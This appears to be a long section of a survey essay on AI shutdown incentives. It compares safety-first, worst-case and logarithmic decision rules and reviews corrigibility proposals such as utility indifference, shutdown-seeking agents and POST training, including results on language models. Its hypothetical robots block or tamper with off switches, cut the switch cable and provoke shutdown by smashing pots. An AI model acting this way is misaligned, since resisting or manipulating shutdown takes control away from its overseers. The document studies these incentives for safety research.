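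There is some evidence that agents get stuck in this way, though it doesn't involve shutdown. Marklund and colleagues point to a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and others, which trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key, and completing the level ends the game. The learned reward was high as the agent climbed, and the trained agent stayed at the top of the ladder indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues imagine a similar problem with an AI therapist. A cured patient stops coming, so a therapist that earns reward for small signs of progress may do best by never completing the cure.

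Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is probably too strict for real systems, where the learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. Their theorem about small shares of value covers only the three-state example, and they leave open how often the problem occurs in practice. They also discuss Bradley Knox and others' (2024) work on learned rewards that measure how good an action is compared with the best one available. With these rewards, switching off at the dock would score 0 and waiting a step would score −0.1, because waiting delays a reward of 10. The robot switches off if the scores are exact, but Knox and colleagues found that agents did poorly in several tasks when the scores were approximate.

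### Risking a life for a longer one

Being off for the whole period is a survival agent's worst outcome, but it isn't ruin, because the agent maximises *expected* running time. Suppose the survival robot has enough battery for 10 more steps. It can reach a charger by crossing a wet floor, but the crossing has a 30 per cent chance of burning out its motor for good. If it reaches the charger, it can run for all 60 steps. Crossing gives an expected 0.7 × 60 = 42 steps and staying put gives 10, so the robot crosses. It would accept any risk of burnout below 1 − 10/60, or about 83 per cent.

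The same robot would also let engineers switch it off for 5 steps to fit a new battery if they then restarted its original code, because it would run for 55 steps instead of 10. It would refuse a new battery that came with a software update.

If the robot is plugged into the mains and certain to run for all 60 steps, it already has the highest possible score, so it would refuse even a one-in-a-million risk of burning out to save every plant in the greenhouse. Shutdown isn't ruin for this robot, since it would risk crossing the wet floor if somebody unplugged it, but an observer who saw only the refusal might conclude that it was.

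A survival objective can depend only on whether the agent lasts to the end. Zimmermann, Henze and Cremers propose scoring an agent's actions by how probable they make its survival until the end of time. Over a period of 60 steps, an agent with a score of this kind would choose a coin toss between surviving all 60 steps and surviving none over a guaranteed 59, because only the coin toss gives it any chance of lasting to the end.

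## When does a safety-first or worst-case rule make shutdown the disaster?

The robot that prefers a coin-toss chance of running for all 60 steps to a guaranteed 59 is following a rule that A. D. Roy proposed for investors in 1952, which is to minimise the probability of ending at or below a disaster level d. For this robot d is 59 steps, so running for 59 steps is as much a disaster as running for none.

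*Comment* (1974), a short note on safety-first investing, contrasts Roy's aim of economic survival with Harry Markowitz's aim of maximising expected utility. Roy doubted Markowitz's aim on practical and philosophical grounds. *Safety Third* (Pav, 2015) quotes Roy's remark that someone seeking advice "will not be grateful for the suggestion that he maximise expected utility".

### Roy's rule

An investor rarely knows the exact probability of disaster, but may be able to estimate the mean result m and the standard deviation σ, which measures how widely results spread around the mean. Roy therefore used Chebyshev's inequality. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the probability of a result k or more standard deviations from the mean is at most 1/k². A result at or below d is at least (m − d)/σ standard deviations below the mean. So if m is above d,

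P(result ≤ d) ≤ σ²/(m − d)²

This bound is smallest when (m − d)/σ is largest, so Roy's investor chooses the option with the highest ratio. Finance textbooks call it the Sharpe ratio, although Pav points out that Roy described it 14 years before William Sharpe did. It is still used as a safety-first rule, and *Risk-Adjusted Policy Learning and the Social Cost of Uncertainty* (2025) uses it to derive a way for a cautious planner to choose a treatment for each case.

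The bound is often far above the true probability of disaster. But if results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), ranking options by the ratio gives the same order as ranking them by that probability.

Suppose the greenhouse has spare pots, so totals can exceed 100, and that totals are normally distributed. If the robot accepts shutdown, the colleague finishes the job with a mean of 90 plants and a standard deviation of 2. If the robot blocks the switch, the mean is 95 but the standard deviation is 10, because a struggle may damage the robot or the plants.

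With a disaster level of 80 plants, accepting shutdown has a ratio of (90 − 80)/2 = 5 and blocking it has a ratio of (95 − 80)/10 = 1.5, so the robot accepts shutdown. Chebyshev's bound limits the chance of disaster to 4 per cent for accepting and 44 per cent for blocking, while the true chances are about one in 3.5 million and 6.7 per cent. With a disaster level of 92, the ratios are −1 and 0.3, so the robot blocks shutdown.

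| Disaster level | Chance of disaster if the robot accepts shutdown | Chance of disaster if it blocks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 plants | 0.00003% | 6.7% | Accept |
| 88 plants | 15.9% | 24.2% | Accept |
| 89 plants | 30.9% | 27.4% | Block |
| 92 plants | 84.1% | 38.2% | Block |

The robot's choice changes at 88.75 plants, where the two ratios are equal. At 89 it blocks shutdown, although it expects the greenhouse to end with 90 plants if it allows shutdown.

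Shutdown protects the robot from disaster when d is 80 but makes disaster more likely when d is 92, although being off is not itself the disaster at any of these levels. A designer might set a high disaster level to make the robot cautious, and would get a robot that resists being switched off.

### What the disaster level measures

The same rule leads to different results if it is applied to something other than the state of the greenhouse. Suppose someone reaches for the switch after the robot has run for 6 hours and potted 40 plants. The table shows how an immediate shutdown scores on four quantities.

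| Quantity scored | Score if the robot goes off now | When shutdown is a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Plants potted by anyone | About 90 | More likely than not if d is above 90 |
| Plants this robot has potted in total | 40 | Certainly, if d is 40 or more |
| Hours this robot has been switched on | 6 | Certainly, if d is 6 or more |
| Plants this robot pots from now on | 0 | Certainly, if d is 0 or more |

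Suppose the robot counts all the plants it has potted itself, and has potted 40 so far. If the disaster level d is 39, the robot has already passed it, and its count can't fall. Every option then has zero probability of disaster, so Roy's rule gives the robot no reason to block the switch or do anything else. If d is 40, being switched off now makes disaster certain, and the robot will spoil any number of other plants to avoid it. But it needs to pot only one more plant, which takes six minutes at a rate of 60 plants in 6 hours. After that, the rule gives it no reason to block the switch.

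A retirement plan has the same structure. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* (2023) applies Roy's rule, with a disaster level of zero, to someone who invests savings and withdraws money on a fixed schedule. The plan succeeds if the savings cover every withdrawal, and having money left over doesn't make it more successful.

An agent whose score is above its disaster level may still be at risk if that score can fall. A trading program with £1,200 in its account and a disaster level of £1,000 could lose the £200 difference tomorrow. Shutting it down after it has sold its investments would remove that risk, so Roy's rule would favour shutdown.

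### Gambling when short of the target

An agent below its disaster level, by contrast, may take very large risks. Suppose an agent has 50 points, needs 100 to avoid disaster, and can get more only by staking points on a bet that doubles the stake with probability 0.45 and otherwise loses it. Each bet loses points on average. The agent succeeds 45 per cent of the time if it stakes all 50 points at once, but only about once in 23,000 attempts if it stakes one point at a time until it has either 100 points or none.

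The mathematicians Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage studied this problem in the 1960s and called the second approach *bold play*. The gambler stakes everything, or just enough to reach the target if that is less. In an unfavourable game of this kind, no other strategy has a higher chance of success, because smaller bets mean playing more rounds at unfavourable odds.

So a robot may treat shutdown as a disaster and still readily risk it. Suppose the robot that counts its own plants has 40, needs more than 70, and can reach only 60 before closing time at its normal speed. Working at that safe speed makes disaster certain. Under Roy's rule, running its motor at a speed that gives a 90 per cent chance of burnout is better, because burning out is no worse than ending the day with 60.

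The ratio (m − d)/σ shows the same reversal. A wider spread makes disaster more likely when the mean is above d but less likely when it is below d, and Pav notes that in the second case the ratio favours higher volatility. With a disaster level of 97 plants, the greenhouse robot has a 57.9 per cent chance of disaster if it blocks the switch and works normally. If working recklessly gives a mean of 92 and a standard deviation of 30, the chance falls to 56.6 per cent, so the robot chooses that even though it expects fewer plants.

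Roy's original setting guarded against this by requiring expected final wealth to be no lower than the disaster level, according to Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*. Researchers often drop this condition for convenience. Chiu and colleagues show that if investors can trade continuously, dropping it either makes the problem trivial or turns it into one of reaching a target, for which the best strategy is to borrow heavily. They restore the condition and add an upper limit on how well funded the investor can become.

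Gambling below the threshold isn't obviously a mistake. Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, defends it for people trying to reach a minimum subsistence level, and cites research on Pakistani farmers and American oil prospectors. A farmer who will otherwise lose the farm may have good reason to take a long shot, but an agent has much less reason to take one when it will otherwise miss a target its designer picked casually.

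### Caps on the chance of disaster

Under Roy's rule, an agent will give up any number of plants for a tiny reduction in risk. Other safety-first rules allow a fixed chance of disaster. *Incorporating Safety-First Constraints in Linear Programming Production Models*, by Atwood, Watts and colleagues, compares Roy's rule with two of these. Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, proposed choosing the option with the highest expected income among those whose chance of disaster is below a cap. Under Shinji Kataoka's rule, the agent also fixes a chance, finds the highest income level that each option's results will fall below no more often than that, and chooses the option with the highest such level.

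If fewer than 80 plants is a disaster and Telser's rule caps the chance of disaster at 10 per cent, the greenhouse robot can either accept shutdown or block it. It blocks, because blocking gives an expected 95 plants and accepting gives 90. If the cap is 5 per cent, the robot accepts shutdown, because blocking carries a 6.7 per cent chance of disaster. Under Kataoka's rule with a permitted 5 per cent chance of falling short, the robot also accepts, because accepting gives a 95 per cent chance of at least about 87 plants and blocking gives the same chance of only about 79. It would block if the permitted chance were above about 27 per cent.

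Atwood and colleagues cite a survey of 149 agricultural producers in twelve US states, many of whom gave answers that suggested safety-first concerns. But enforcing a cap on the chance of a shortfall can be expensive if the farmer relies on a bound instead of the true probability. In their example, a farmer who grows carrots, celery, cucumbers and peppers wants no more than a 25 per cent chance of earning less than $60,000. Using a bound similar to Chebyshev's led to a mix of crops with an expected income of $66,002 and a one-in-six chance of falling short. Ignoring risk altogether gave an expected income of $77,996 and the same chance of falling short.

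A cap meant to stop a robot from blocking shutdown also has a loophole, because the robot can decide at random. Suppose the robot with the 5 per cent cap can toss a coin to decide whether to block. The toss has a 3.3 per cent chance of disaster, which is within the cap, and a mean of 92.5 plants, compared with 90 from accepting shutdown, so the robot prefers the toss. It can get a higher mean still by blocking with a probability of about 75 per cent, which brings its total chance of disaster up to the cap.

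This violates independence, an axiom of expected utility theory. Under independence, an agent that prefers accepting shutdown to blocking it also prefers accepting to any random mixture of the two. Arzac points out that a fixed cap on the chance of disaster violates both independence and continuity. If an option's chance of disaster is already at the cap, no increase in expected wealth can make up for even the slightest increase in that chance.

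Arzac and Vijay Bawa later developed a version that also covers cases in which no option meets the cap. In those cases, the agent minimises the chance of disaster, as under Roy's rule. It considers the mean only once the cap is met. *Lexicographic Ordering and Loss Aversion among Low-Income Farmers* (Roumasset, 2023) uses a model in this family as an alternative to expected utility. An agent of this kind strongly resists shutdown only while its chance of disaster is above the cap.

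### A drop in utility at the disaster level

An investor who cares only about expected wealth and the chance of disaster, and who accepts the axioms of expected utility theory, must have a particular utility function. Arzac takes this result from Markowitz. Utility rises steadily with wealth, except for a sudden drop at the disaster level. If K is the size of the drop, the expected utility of an option is

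mean − K × (probability of disaster)

With d at 80, accepting shutdown scores 90 and blocking scores 95 − 0.067K, so the robot accepts if K is more than about 75 plants. With d at 92, the robot blocks however large K is, because blocking has both the higher mean and the lower chance of disaster.

The drop makes disaster worse without making it ruin. If K is 1,000, each percentage point of risk counts as a loss of 10 plants, so the robot will take that risk for 11. *Withdrawal Success Optimization* describes a similar 2009 model by Haim and Moshe Levy, which takes a weighted average of an ordinary utility function and the probability of reaching the disaster level or better.

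Arzac shows that an investor with this kind of utility function will always invest at least a little in a favourable asset, because a small enough stake adds hardly any risk of disaster. The result doesn't carry over to an off switch, because the robot can't partly block the switch.

Any finite drop also limits how much it makes sense to give up for safety. *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion* (Ayres and Sandilya, 1986) shows that expected utility, as usually applied, limits the share of utility it makes sense to give up to avoid a catastrophe, and that this limit falls in proportion to the catastrophe's probability. A robot that expects to pot 55 more plants, and scores burnout as 0, would give up at most 0.55 of a plant to remove a 1 per cent risk of burnout. Adding a drop of 1,000 raises this limit to 10.55 plants, but the robot would still give up only about a thousandth of a plant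 to remove a one-in-a-million risk.

Roy's own rule also fits expected utility, as Pav suggests in passing, if every result above d scores 1 and every other result scores 0. The expected utility is then the probability of avoiding disaster. With almost any other utility function, maximising expected utility conflicts with minimising the chance of disaster, and *Risk and Uncertainty* argues that nobody can generally maximise both expected utility and the probability of a gain. So Roy's rule obeys the continuity axiom, even though no gain can compensate for a higher chance of disaster, because all results above d score the same.

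### When gains still count but never enough

An agent that values every extra plant but refuses to risk disaster for any number of them must violate the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) defines such an agent with an axiom called Safety First, in which one outcome, o†, is critically unsafe. If p and q are gambles in which nothing unsafe can happen, the agent prefers q to a gamble that gives o† with any positive probability ε and p otherwise, however good p is and however poor q is.

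This breaks continuity. Getting 56 plants for certain is better than getting 55 for certain, but a gamble that gives 56 plants with any chance of shutdown is worse than 55 for certain. So no gamble between 56 plants and shutdown is exactly as good as 55 plants for certain.

Shakerinava and colleagues build on a 1954 theorem by Melvin Hausner. If an agent's preferences satisfy every axiom of expected utility theory except continuity, they can still be represented by a lexicographic utility, a list of numbers in which later ones only break ties. With one unsafe outcome, two numbers are enough. The agent first compares the probability of staying safe, then uses expected reward to break ties. In their example, an agent on a small map passes up a large reward because the route to it is riskier. From another square, where both routes are equally risky, it goes for the reward.

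Exact ties are rare outside such examples, so a robot that puts staying on first would hardly ever consider the plants. Some researchers therefore treat options as tied when their first numbers are close, and let the second number decide. This makes the robot useful again, but also lets it accept small risks of shutdown to help the plants.

The axiom makes shutdown ruin only if the designer, or training, makes being off the outcome o†. Shakerinava and colleagues have other dangers in mind, and mention Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being. If o† is an injury to a person, a robot that is less likely to injure someone when off will accept shutdown, however many plants are at stake.

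Kirk (2026), in *Continuation–Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure*, argues that strict priority for survival is not a matter of preference. Any reward assigned after an irreversible failure, including the usual zero, is a modelling choice that can change which strategy ranks best. Kirk requires a ranking that doesn't depend on this choice and adds two further conditions. The resulting rule compares the chances of survival first. It compares expected rewards only if those chances are equal, and only over runs that never end in failure.

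The argument depends on leaving out the rewards before failure as well as those after it. An agent could instead add up its rewards until it fails, and its ranking still wouldn't depend on what follows. Kirk's conditions rule this out because nothing that happens in a run counts if the run ends in failure. If a robot pots 50 plants before burning out, they count for nothing, although they are still in the greenhouse. Since every real machine eventually fails, no run would count, and the robot would have no reason to pot anything.

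The rule can also lead an agent to choose certain failure, because it compares options first by their chance of surviving the first step, then the second, and so on. Suppose one option is certain to survive the first step and certain to fail on the second. Another has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on the first step and never fails if it survives that step. The rule favours the first option. Kirk claims that the rule is what remains when the penalty for failure grows without limit, but the penalty Kirk defines would favour the second option, so the claim seems wrong as stated.

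### When zero scores minus infinity

Logarithmic utility can also make an agent refuse any risk of a particular loss, but the loss is usually of money. When Daniel Bernoulli wrote *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (1738; English translation 1954), mathematicians accepted the rule of averaging the possible gains. He proposed scoring a person's wealth by its logarithm instead. Doubling wealth then adds the same utility at any level, and utility falls towards minus infinity as wealth approaches zero.

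In 1956 the engineer John Kelly showed that a gambler's wealth grows fastest in the long run if each bet maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If a bet pays even money and wins with probability p, where p is above one half, the gambler should stake a fraction 2p − 1 of current wealth. With a 60 per cent chance of winning, the stake is 20 per cent.

A gambler who maximises expected wealth would stake everything every time. After ten bets, expected wealth would be about six times the starting amount, but there would be a 99.4 per cent chance that the gambler had lost everything. Kelly's gambler never stakes everything on a bet that could lose, however good the odds.

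An agent can be shut down without its wealth falling to zero. If someone switches off a trading program with £1,000 in its account, the £1,000 is still there, and its logarithm is about 6.9. The greenhouse robot that counts every plant also loses little, because shutdown leaves 90 plants, and the logarithm of 90 is only slightly below that of 95. Shutdown scores minus infinity only if it reduces the quantity inside the logarithm to zero, as it does when that quantity is the number of plants the robot pots from now on.

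Shutdown is no longer ruin for a robot that scores the logarithm of its plants if it counts even one plant it has already potted. Suppose the robot expects to pot 55 more plants, or 56 if it first tries a manoeuvre that might burn out its motor. If it scores only future plants, it refuses the manoeuvre at any level of risk. If it also counts one earlier plant, burnout leaves a total of 1, whose logarithm is 0, so the robot accepts any risk of burnout below about 0.44 per cent. This limit is stricter than the 1.8 per cent for a robot that maximises expected plants.

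### Ruin in insurance

Insurance mathematicians define ruin more narrowly. In the standard Cramér–Lundberg model, an insurer starts with a reserve of money, collects premiums at a steady rate and pays claims that arrive at random. Ruin is the first moment when the reserve falls below zero. Zero is an absorbing barrier because the insurer is then out of business, even if later premiums would have covered the debt.

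If an insurer's premiums exceed its average claims by a fraction θ and it starts with no reserve, it eventually goes bankrupt with probability 1/(1 + θ). *Exact solution of the ruin problem in the Cramér–Lundberg with proportional investments* (2026) gives this classical figure as about 91 per cent for one of its cases, where θ is 10 per cent. If claim sizes follow the usual exponential distribution, starting with a reserve of 50 times the average claim cuts that probability to about 1 per cent.

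Minimising the probability of ruin can require taking some risk. The same paper lets the insurer keep part of its reserve in a risky asset, and proves that in a case with no starting capital, some risky investment gives a lower probability of ruin than none. It also warns against a common approximation for large reserves. In one case, the approximate solution was to put the whole reserve into the risky asset, but the exact solution was to put in only part.

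For a robot, the reserve might be battery charge. If the battery runs flat and nobody can recharge it, the robot has hit the barrier and shutdown is ruin. Pressing the off switch while the battery is half full doesn't bring the reserve to zero. It saves the remaining charge, so an agent that minimised the probability of a flat battery would have a reason to switch itself off.

*Maximizing Utility of Consumption Subject to a Constraint* (2012) models an investor who maximizes utility from consumption while limiting the probability of ruin, which means running out of money before death. The time of death is random. An investor who dies with money left has avoided ruin, so a shorter life makes ruin less likely. An AI agent with the same objective would count an early shutdown as a success if it still had money.

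### Worst cases

Maximin compares options only by their worst possible results. A normal distribution has no worst result, so suppose the colleague would never leave fewer than 84 plants, while a struggle over the switch could leave only 60. The robot that counts every plant then accepts shutdown. Under maximin, an agent avoids shutdown only if being off has the lowest score of anything that could happen, and it favours shutdown when staying on could do worse.

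An agent that gives being off the lowest score may still do nothing to prevent it. If the robot that counts only its own future plants always faces a one-in-a-billion chance of a power surge that destroys it, its worst result is 0 plants whether it blocks the switch or lets it work. Maximin compares only the worst results, not their probabilities, so the robot is indifferent between the two. Under Roy's rule with d at 0, the same robot would block the switch, because blocking cuts its chance of disaster from certainty to one in a billion.

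A less extreme rule uses the average utility over the worst fraction α of cases, called *conditional value-at-risk*, instead of the utility of the single worst case. *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]* (2026) shows that this average approaches the worst case as α shrinks. It also equals the expected utility against an imagined opponent who can multiply the probability of any state by up to 1/α. This opponent can make any bad state more likely, whereas the worst-case reading of AIXI is pessimistic only about the probability its model leaves unassigned.

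If α is 5 per cent, a 1 per cent chance of burnout counts as 20 per cent. The robot that expects to pot 55 plants would accept a burnout risk of only about 0.09 per cent to pot one more, a twentieth of what it would accept if it maximised expected plants. But every risk of 5 per cent or more gives a score of 0, so the robot would have no reason to reduce a 90 per cent risk of burnout to 10 per cent.

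For the robot that counts every plant, the same rule favours accepting shutdown, because most of the bad cases come from blocking it. With the normal distributions used above, the robot accepts shutdown if it averages over about the worst 61 per cent of cases or fewer.

*Maximin Safety* (2015) compares maximin with two other rules that use no probabilities. Under minimax regret, the agent picks the option whose largest possible shortfall from the best available option is smallest. Under maximin safety, it picks the option whose smallest possible margin over the worst available option is largest. Under either rule, adding an option the agent would never take can change its choice.

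For the robot that may have an oil leak, accepting shutdown leaves 90 plants whether or not there is a leak. Blocking leaves 95 if the robot is sound and 20 if it leaks. The robot accepts under both maximin and minimax regret, but maximin safety ranks the two options equally, because each is the worse one in one of the two cases. Suppose the robot could also block the switch and work at double speed, which would leave 85 plants if it is sound and none if it leaks. Accepting beats this new option by only 5 plants if the robot is sound, whereas blocking and working normally beats it by at least 10 in either case. Under maximin safety, the robot therefore blocks the switch and works normally, even though it never chooses double speed.

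## Can designers choose how an agent scores being off?

In most of the cases so far, the score for being off followed from a count of plants, a zero in the training code or the position of a disaster level, and nobody chose it with the off switch in mind. A designer could deliberately score being off exactly as high as staying on, or higher than anything else. Other proposals avoid having to choose a score, either by training the agent not to compare long runs with short ones or by keeping interruptions out of what it learns from.

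### Making being off as good as staying on

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study an agent that acts once, sees whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and then acts again. An ordinary utility function scores the result unless the button is pressed, in which case the agent gets a fixed score c for shutting down and less for anything else. They prove that the agent will accept a loss to prevent the press if c is too low, and to cause it if c is too high.

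Suppose the greenhouse will end with 100 plants if nobody presses the button, and the chance of a press is 0.5. By tampering, the robot can cut that chance to 0.1 or raise it to 0.9, but tampering lowers the unpressed total to 96. If c is the score designers assign to being off, the robot's expected score is 50 + 0.5c if it leaves the button alone, 86.4 + 0.1c if it makes a press less likely, and 9.6 + 0.9c if it makes a press more likely. The robot therefore makes a press less likely if c is below 91, makes it more likely if c is above 101, and leaves the button alone if c is between them. If tampering loses only one plant, that range shrinks to between 97.75 and 100.25. If tampering loses none, the robot has no reason to tamper only when c is exactly 100.

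Soares and colleagues suggest setting c to the highest score the agent could get with the button unpressed, which is 100 here. They prefer this to penalising the agent for tampering, because a penalised agent still has a reason to look for loopholes in the penalty's definition that would let it influence its programmers. They compare the penalty to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread.

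A fixed score goes out of date, however. If the compost runs low and the robot can now reach only 70 plants, a score of 100 for being off gives it a strong reason to get the button pressed. A delivery of extra pots would instead give it a reason to keep the button from being pressed.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already described a correction that keeps up with such changes. Let u be the agent's original utility function. Let U(on) and U(off) be the expected utilities of staying on and going off, given everything that has happened up to the moment that decides between them. The new utility v equals u in every world where the agent stays on. In worlds where it goes off,

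v = u − U(off) + U(on)

The greenhouse robot expects 100 plants if it stays on and 90 if it is shut down, so the correction adds 10 and being off scores 100. If the compost runs low and the figures fall to 70 and 65, the correction adds 5 and being off scores 70. The expected loss from shutdown, C, is zero in both cases, so the robot won't spoil a single plant to change the chance of the shutdown button being pressed.

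Armstrong's example is an AI that someone can blow up at the first hint of defection. If the AI were indifferent to being blown up and decided to defect, it would have no reason to seize the detonator first, since that would only complicate its plan. Designers could make an AI indifferent without understanding its goals, but they would need to be able to access and change its utility function. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) think it would be considerably harder to create an AI with such a precise balance than to reward one for shutting down.

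### Why an indifferent agent neglects its switch

*Utility indifference*, an entry on the alignment reference site Arbital, sets a more ambitious aim, which is that the agent should neither prevent nor cause the press and should also want the switch to keep existing and working. Armstrong's correction doesn't achieve this, because it makes being off score the same as staying on, whatever the robot does before the press. The robot therefore plans as if nobody will ever switch it off.

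Suppose the cable to the off switch runs across the potting bench, and cutting it would make room for one more pot. With the cable in place, the robot expects a score of 100 whether or not anyone presses the switch. Without the cable, it expects 101. Being shut down wouldn't lower its score, but its objective gives no credit for keeping the switch working, so it cuts the cable to gain the extra point.

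The robot neglects the colleague in the same way. It would use up the compost the colleague would need after a shutdown if that let it pot one extra plant. A shutdown would then leave 40 plants instead of 90, but the correction would grow from 10 to 61, so being off would score 101 instead of 100.

The LessWrong entry *utility indifference* describes a version with a similar offset and reports that people now think it is flawed, after an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein. The entry recommends being suspicious of any formula that puts a minus sign in front of a utility function. In the greenhouse, the minus sign before U(off) hides the loss of the colleague's 50 plants.

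Armstrong warns that the event that decides between on and off should be something like a quantum measurement, whose probability stays fixed. If the robot became certain that its owner was about to press the switch, U(on) would be an average over worlds it considers impossible, and calculating it would mean dividing zero by zero. Armstrong also warns that an AI that rewrites itself may undermine the correction. He expects it to keep the correction as long as it has no special reason to drop it, but it could, for example, raise the utility of defecting in situations the correction doesn't cover.

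### Making shutdown the goal

Goldstein and Robinson propose an agent whose only final goal is to be shut down. Such an agent would press its off switch at once if it could, so the designers block its access until it has done some useful work. They might lock the switch in a safe and open the safe once the greenhouse is full.

The obstacles also work as a tripwire. If a cryptographic code locks the safe, an agent that learns to hack will open the safe and switch itself off, and the designers will learn from the shutdown that it could hack.

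Goldstein and Robinson also argue that shutdown is an unusually safe goal to pursue to extremes. An agent that wants at least a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has made them, so it may keep making and checking more, using up resources that people need. An agent that has shut down can't do anything more to make sure. A running agent is also unlikely to believe falsely that it has shut down, since, as Descartes pointed out, anything that is thinking can be certain that it exists.

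Martin and colleagues suggest a similar tripwire based on their theorem that negative rewards make being off the best outcome. An agent with such rewards would destroy itself once it became capable of doing so, instead of improving itself further. Unlike other tripwires, this one doesn't require anyone to specify and detect a forbidden act, and a very intelligent agent might get around such a specification. They concede that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a significant design challenge.

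For an agent like this, the worst outcome may be running forever. Soares and colleagues point out that if the agent can't reach its own shutdown button, it might deliberately do harm to persuade people to press it.

Suppose the greenhouse robot again gets −1 an hour, with γ = 0.9. The owner has promised to switch it off when it finishes potting, which will take 6 hours, but will switch it off within an hour if it starts smashing pots. Finishing has a return of about −4.7 and smashing pots has a return of −1 at worst, so the robot smashes pots.

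Goldstein and Robinson reply that designers can change the incentives, for example with a slow shutdown. If the robot misbehaves, the owner cuts its computing power until it is almost off and can do nothing to speed up the process. If this lasts 10 hours, smashing pots has a return of about −6.5, and the robot prefers to finish the job. This works only if the owner never cuts the power completely in an emergency, or if the robot can't create an emergency that would force her to.

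They also see early failures as a chance to learn. If an AI makes disturbing pictures so that its users will turn it off, the designers learn what to fix, and the AI is already off. That is a reasonable answer when the harm is a disturbing picture, but a weaker one when the agent can do serious damage on its first attempt. They also accept that it might be impossible to design effective obstacles for a superintelligent agent.

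Training could also produce the wrong goal. An agent rewarded for pressing a shutdown button may come to care about pressing the button rather than shutting down, and then disconnect the button so that it can keep pressing it. An agent that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the world to be sure that every copy was off. It might also resist having its goal changed, because without that goal it would be less likely to shut down.

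### Removing the comparison

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents that have no preference about how long they run. A *trajectory* is one possible run of the agent, from start to shutdown. An agent satisfies Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) if it has preferences between many pairs of same-length trajectories but none between trajectories of different lengths. Here an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it sometimes chooses X and sometimes Y.

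An ordinary utility function can't produce this pattern. By Thornley's Second Theorem, an agent with complete preferences is neutral between a short run and a long one only if it values them exactly equally, and one extra plant in either run gives it a preference.

Thornley therefore gives up completeness, and argues that incomplete preferences are ordinary. Someone might choose at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet always choose mint with chocolate chips over plain mint. That person would presumably choose pistachio if the mint had something horrible in it. A POST-agent's preferences are more incomplete than this, because no improvement or worsening, however large, gives it a preference between runs of different lengths.

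With some other conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls Neutrality+. Roughly, the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how its actions change the probabilities of running for different lengths of time. Suppose the robot can cut the chance of a noon shutdown from 0.5 to 0.1 by tampering with the switch, but would lose one plant by doing so. Under Neutrality+, it would ignore the lower chance of shutdown and count only the lost plant, so it would not tamper.

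| Action | Plants if it stops at noon | Plants if it stops in the evening | Expected plants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch alone | 30 | 60 | 45 |
| Tamper with the switch | 29 | 59 | 56 |

A robot that maximises expected plants tampers, because tampering raises the expected number from 45 to 56. A neutral robot leaves the switch alone, because tampering loses it a plant however long it runs. If tampering lost no plants, neutrality would give the robot no reason to refrain, so Thornley relies on people to ensure that interfering loses the robot at least a little.

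One objection is that others can exploit an agent with incomplete preferences through a series of trades. The ice-cream eater might swap mint with chocolate chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than what they started with. An agent that foresaw this might complete its preferences to protect itself. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the loss by making a plan and sticking to it. Some philosophers consider that irrational, since it lets past choices affect present ones, but a designer only needs to know that an agent can do it.

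### Training agents to vary the length of their runs

Since lacking a preference means choosing at random, a trainer can encourage it by paying less for lengths that the agent has chosen often. The agent plays a series of short games that look identical to it. In each game, the trainer multiplies its ordinary reward by

λ^(n − E/k)

where n is the number of times it has already chosen this length, E is the number of games played so far, k is the number of available lengths, and λ is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9. Suppose an agent has played ten games, seven long and three short. The multiplier is now 0.81 for another long game and about 1.23 for a short one. The agent can't remember the earlier games, so it can't take turns between the lengths. Its best policy is to pick each length with equal probability and then play that length as well as possible.

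Thornley and several coauthors first tested this reward in 2024 on very simple agents that collected coins on small grids. In one grid, a game ended after four moves unless the agent walked over a button that added four more. Agents with an ordinary reward pressed the button almost every time and took a coin worth 3. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time, taking the coin worth 3 when they did and a coin worth 2 when they didn't. They learned to collect coins about as quickly as the agents with the ordinary reward.

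To get an equal split between lengths, the trainer also has to divide each reward by the most the agent could earn at the length it chose, which nobody would know exactly in a real job. Thornley's group tested how much this matters by skipping the division and varying one coin's value from a tenth of the other's to ten times as much. The agents still chose the less common length at least 11% of the time.

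In 2026 Carissa Cullen and colleagues extended the tests to neural networks and to grids the agents had not seen in training. They measured neutrality on a scale from 0, for an agent that always picks the same length, to 1, for an agent that chooses evenly between lengths. With the new reward, agents trained by two learning algorithms scored 0.75 and 0.77, while ordinary agents scored close to 0. The neutral agents collected 74 per cent of the coins available at the lengths they chose, a share 11 and 18 per cent higher than that of the ordinary agents. Cullen and colleagues had not expected the higher share, and suspect that choosing at random kept the agents from fitting the training grids too closely.

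They also trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 2,048 written multiple-choice problems about short and long runs. The harder test used 500 problems of a kind the models had not trained on. As in the greenhouse table, a model could make an early shutdown less likely by accepting a lower expected score at every run length, which raised its expected score overall.

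| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of choosing a long run | 99.5% | 48.7% | 78.9% | 50.2% |
| Average probability of paying to influence shutdown | 62.0% | 29.7% | 41.8% | 22.7% |
| Share of problems where paying was the likeliest choice | 59.4% | 0.6% | 53.0% | 0% |

The bottom row makes the result look better than it is. A fully neutral model would never give up score to influence shutdown, but Qwen would still do so about three times in ten if it chose according to its probabilities. Llama went beyond neutrality and became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so improved its score at every length. These are answers to written problems, so they don't show how either model would act during a long task with access to a real switch.

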